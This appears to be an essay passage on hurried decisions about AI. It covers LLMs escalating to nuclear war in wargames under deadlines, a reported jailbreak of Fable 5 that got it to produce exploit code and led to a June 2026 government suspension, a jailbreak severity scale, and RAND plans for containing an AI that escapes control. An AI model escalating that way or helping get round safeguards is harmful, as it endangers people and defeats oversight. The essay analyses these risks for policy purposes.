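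The evidence that deadlines affected GPT-5.2's play is thin. All six of its wins in 12 games came in games with deadlines, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time if the wins were distributed at random. But Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, and acknowledges that this makes their effects hard to separate. Some of the deadline games were about fear of a first strike or the survival of a regime, which might lead a player to escalate even without a deadline.

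All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of an accident rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one. It had chosen 725, a broad campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, and 950, a final nuclear warning. Both stopped short of all-out war but were extreme for a model that rarely used nuclear weapons without a deadline.

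Newer models have since replaced all three, so the win rates are a poor guide to what current systems would do. The more lasting lesson is that testing a model only without deadlines can mislead, since someone who had tried GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have judged it the most restrained of the three.

### Taking a machine's advice in a hurry

Even if a language model only advises on nuclear decisions, hurried officials might follow its advice without checking it. In 2024 Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the system. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them worse, because the experts relied more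 on bad advice.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the person and the kind of help. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles in 2024 and found that time pressure changed which forms of AI assistance were most useful. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the assistance differently from the others. High stakes may have the opposite effect from a short deadline. Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith found that people detecting fake reviews used AI advice more sensibly when they had more money to lose, and were better at discounting poor advice.

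Relying on the model can still be a hurried person's best option. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and an official with a free afternoon catches half of its errors without overruling any right answers, so together they are right 90 per cent of the time. With only ten minutes, the official catches no errors and accuracy falls to 80 per cent, which is better than the 60 per cent the official might manage alone in that time. This argument is weakest in a crisis unlike anything in the model's training or testing, because nobody knows whether the model would still be right 80 per cent of the time.

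These experiments used puzzles, reviews and tissue images, which called for quick answers that researchers could mark right or wrong. The results apply better to an analyst checking a satellite photograph in a hurry than to a cabinet deciding how to answer an ultimatum.

### Two hurried decisions at AI companies

On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody had set them a deadline, but Helen Toner, one of the four, later explained that they moved fast and in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their authority, but on a shortened timetable and without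 a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and another of the four, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, relying heavily on material from one other executive. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal. The directors apparently had time to plan for the aftermath, but they used little of it to consider how staff and investors would react.

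On a Tuesday in February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and refused. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk," a label no American business had received before. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. By Monday Altman had conceded that the company should not have rushed and that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI amended it to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans more explicitly. As with JPMorgan's contract for Bear Stearns, the deal was easy to repair because both sides still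 wanted it. Anthropic's dispute was harder to undo, and the two sides were still in court in April (Axios, *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). No outside event required an answer by Friday, so the Pentagon could have extended the talks without much harm.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Both models were offline by Friday night.

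The table combines Herrera and Nolan's account with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| When | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards | People familiar with Amazon |
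| Early Friday | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official |
| Friday, 1:00 p.m. | The government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without details of the threat | A source at Anthropic |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | An export control order from the Commerce Department reached Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access | Axios, Herrera and Nolan |

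Based on these times, the government issued a formal order about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic had less than four and a half hours between the call its source described and the order.

The two sides describe Friday very differently. In Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, White House adviser David Sacks says officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of requests. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the company's attitude. The source close to Anthropic says the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a national security threat.

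The two accounts are partly compatible. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards, so the company could have known about the flaw without knowing how seriously the government took it. Anthropic wrote that night that the government had offered only verbal evidence, but that Anthropic had seen a report it believed was the basis for the order. Both sides also agree that Amodei spoke to officials and argued that the flaw was minor. They disagree about when the talks began and how much the government disclosed. A log of Friday's calls would settle at least the timing.

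The decision depended heavily on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it had reported on Friday night that other public models could find the vulnerabilities. Government testers could probably have checked that claim within hours by giving other models the same prompts.

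Officials may have had other reasons. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company, which would mean it had no chance to respond. If this was the main worry, comparing models would not have resolved it.

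Accounts of Friday mention only two options that officials gave Anthropic, a fix or a withdrawal. Anthropic could hardly have produced a fix within 90 minutes, since it trained the classifier that now blocks the technique over the following weeks. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone discussed a middle course, such as switching off Fable's help with computer security over the weekend while government experts tested it. The order required approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use the models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

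Officials may have thought of export controls first because they had already considered them for a different problem. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with controls a couple of weeks earlier, over access to Mythos by a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A more suitable procedure barely existed, because President Trump had signed an order only ten days before to set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

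There is a reasonable case for what the officials did. If Fable really let ordinary users attack banks, each extra day would have added to the danger, while a suspension was reversible. The talks had stalled by the following Tuesday, but the government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on 1 July. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests.

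Still, a suspension for a weekend of testing would have given the government the same immediate protection and set a date for deciding again. Nolan quotes a policy researcher who warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. The order also changed how the government treated later releases. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

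### Promises made in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure once a stated threshold is crossed. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will make sure the public can't get that help. Making the promise in advance lets people argue about what to do before they face a deadline.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Under the same policy, it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. The company could do this without first settling the question, and it could still sell the model.

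A pause sets a company back far more than extra safeguards do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. His argument is serious, because a careful company that stops may leave the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic could have considered competition when it made the commitment in 2023, because it was just as foreseeable then.

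If a pause would cost a company $10 billion and breaking its promise to pause would cost $1 billion, outsiders should expect it to break the promise. Companies can lower the cost of keeping their promises by promising only what rivals also promise, but then each needs a way to check on the others. A law that binds every developer would remove much of the cost of going first. Governments also have trouble following their own advance plans, and Swiss officials set aside the one they had prepared for Credit Suisse.

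The June order shows what can happen without any agreed threshold. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that companies have no shared standard for which jailbreaks are urgent, and governments have none for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | How Amazon's finding would probably score |
|---|---|
| How far it takes the user beyond existing tools | Low, because weaker models could do the same |
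| How many kinds of attack it helps with | Low, because it was narrow |
| How little effort it takes to use | High, because it amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in some code |
| How easily others could find it | High, for the same reason |

The scores in the table are estimates based on Anthropic's descriptions, and officials might have disputed the first row. Even agreed scores would not have settled what to do on 12 June, because two were high, two were low, and there is no published rule for combining them. Anthropic has promised to respond immediately to the most severe jailbreaks. A government would also need a stated response to those in the middle of the scale, because people will disagree most about them.

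### Planning for an AI emergency

RAND, an American research organization, published a plan in 2025 for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. It covers detecting such an incident, warning people with authority, and containing the system. The part on warnings is probably the most useful, because governments can set up contact points and reporting rules now, whatever form the emergency takes. In June 2026 Jassy told White House officials about the jailbreak on a call scheduled for another subject, which is a poor way for a government to learn of something it considers a threat.

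The other parts depend more on guesses. Developers will often be the first to see signs that a system is out of control, and they may have commercial reasons to doubt those signs. Containing the system is even harder. In another RAND study, Michael Vermeer considered last resorts against an AI system that had spread across the world's computers, including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with nuclear explosions at high altitude. Because these measures are so destructive, there is good reason to focus most of the planning effort on the early stages.

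Capability-based planning doesn't require predicting the exact emergency. Mengesha and colleagues, who proposed it for AI, listed 65 capabilities and rated 13 of them in a pilot. With the other 52 still unrated, the pilot is better evidence that the method can work than of how prepared anyone is. The list's usefulness also depends on the tests behind it. The events of June suggest some that a government could time, such as how long its experts need to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on five other models and explain the result to a minister.

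Exercises can reveal gaps of this kind. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, led a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. After a second exercise that September, it published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. RAND has also had players act as a president's national security advisers during a cyberattack in which an AI system might have been acting on its own. Much of the response depended on who or what was responsible, and the players could not tell. No study has compared officials who took part in such exercises with similar officials who did not, so the case for them rests on the gaps they expose and on the better evidence from aviation. The exercises would be more realistic if some included a company that had its own lawyers and customers and a reason to disagree.

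### AI advisers

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help decision makers cope with faster change, and a model can read a pile of reports faster than any staff. The experiments on hurried users suggest asking it for things that people can check. A model might list the facts that would change the decision, find the disputed passage in a contract, or point out that two agencies' figures conflict. If officials also want a recommendation, they should write down their own view first, so they notice when the model changes their minds.

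Officials would also need to test a model before a crisis, with and without a deadline in the scenario, because Payne's results suggest that a deadline might change its advice. Asking a second model from a different company could catch some errors, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. A model's maker may also have a stake in the decision, as it clearly would have if officials had used Fable to judge whether the government should withdraw Fable.

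AI advisers can also become unavailable. Nolan quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable before it went offline. They lost access less than five hours after an order from another country's government. A crisis team that depends on a model therefore needs a second one it can switch to and staff who can work without either.
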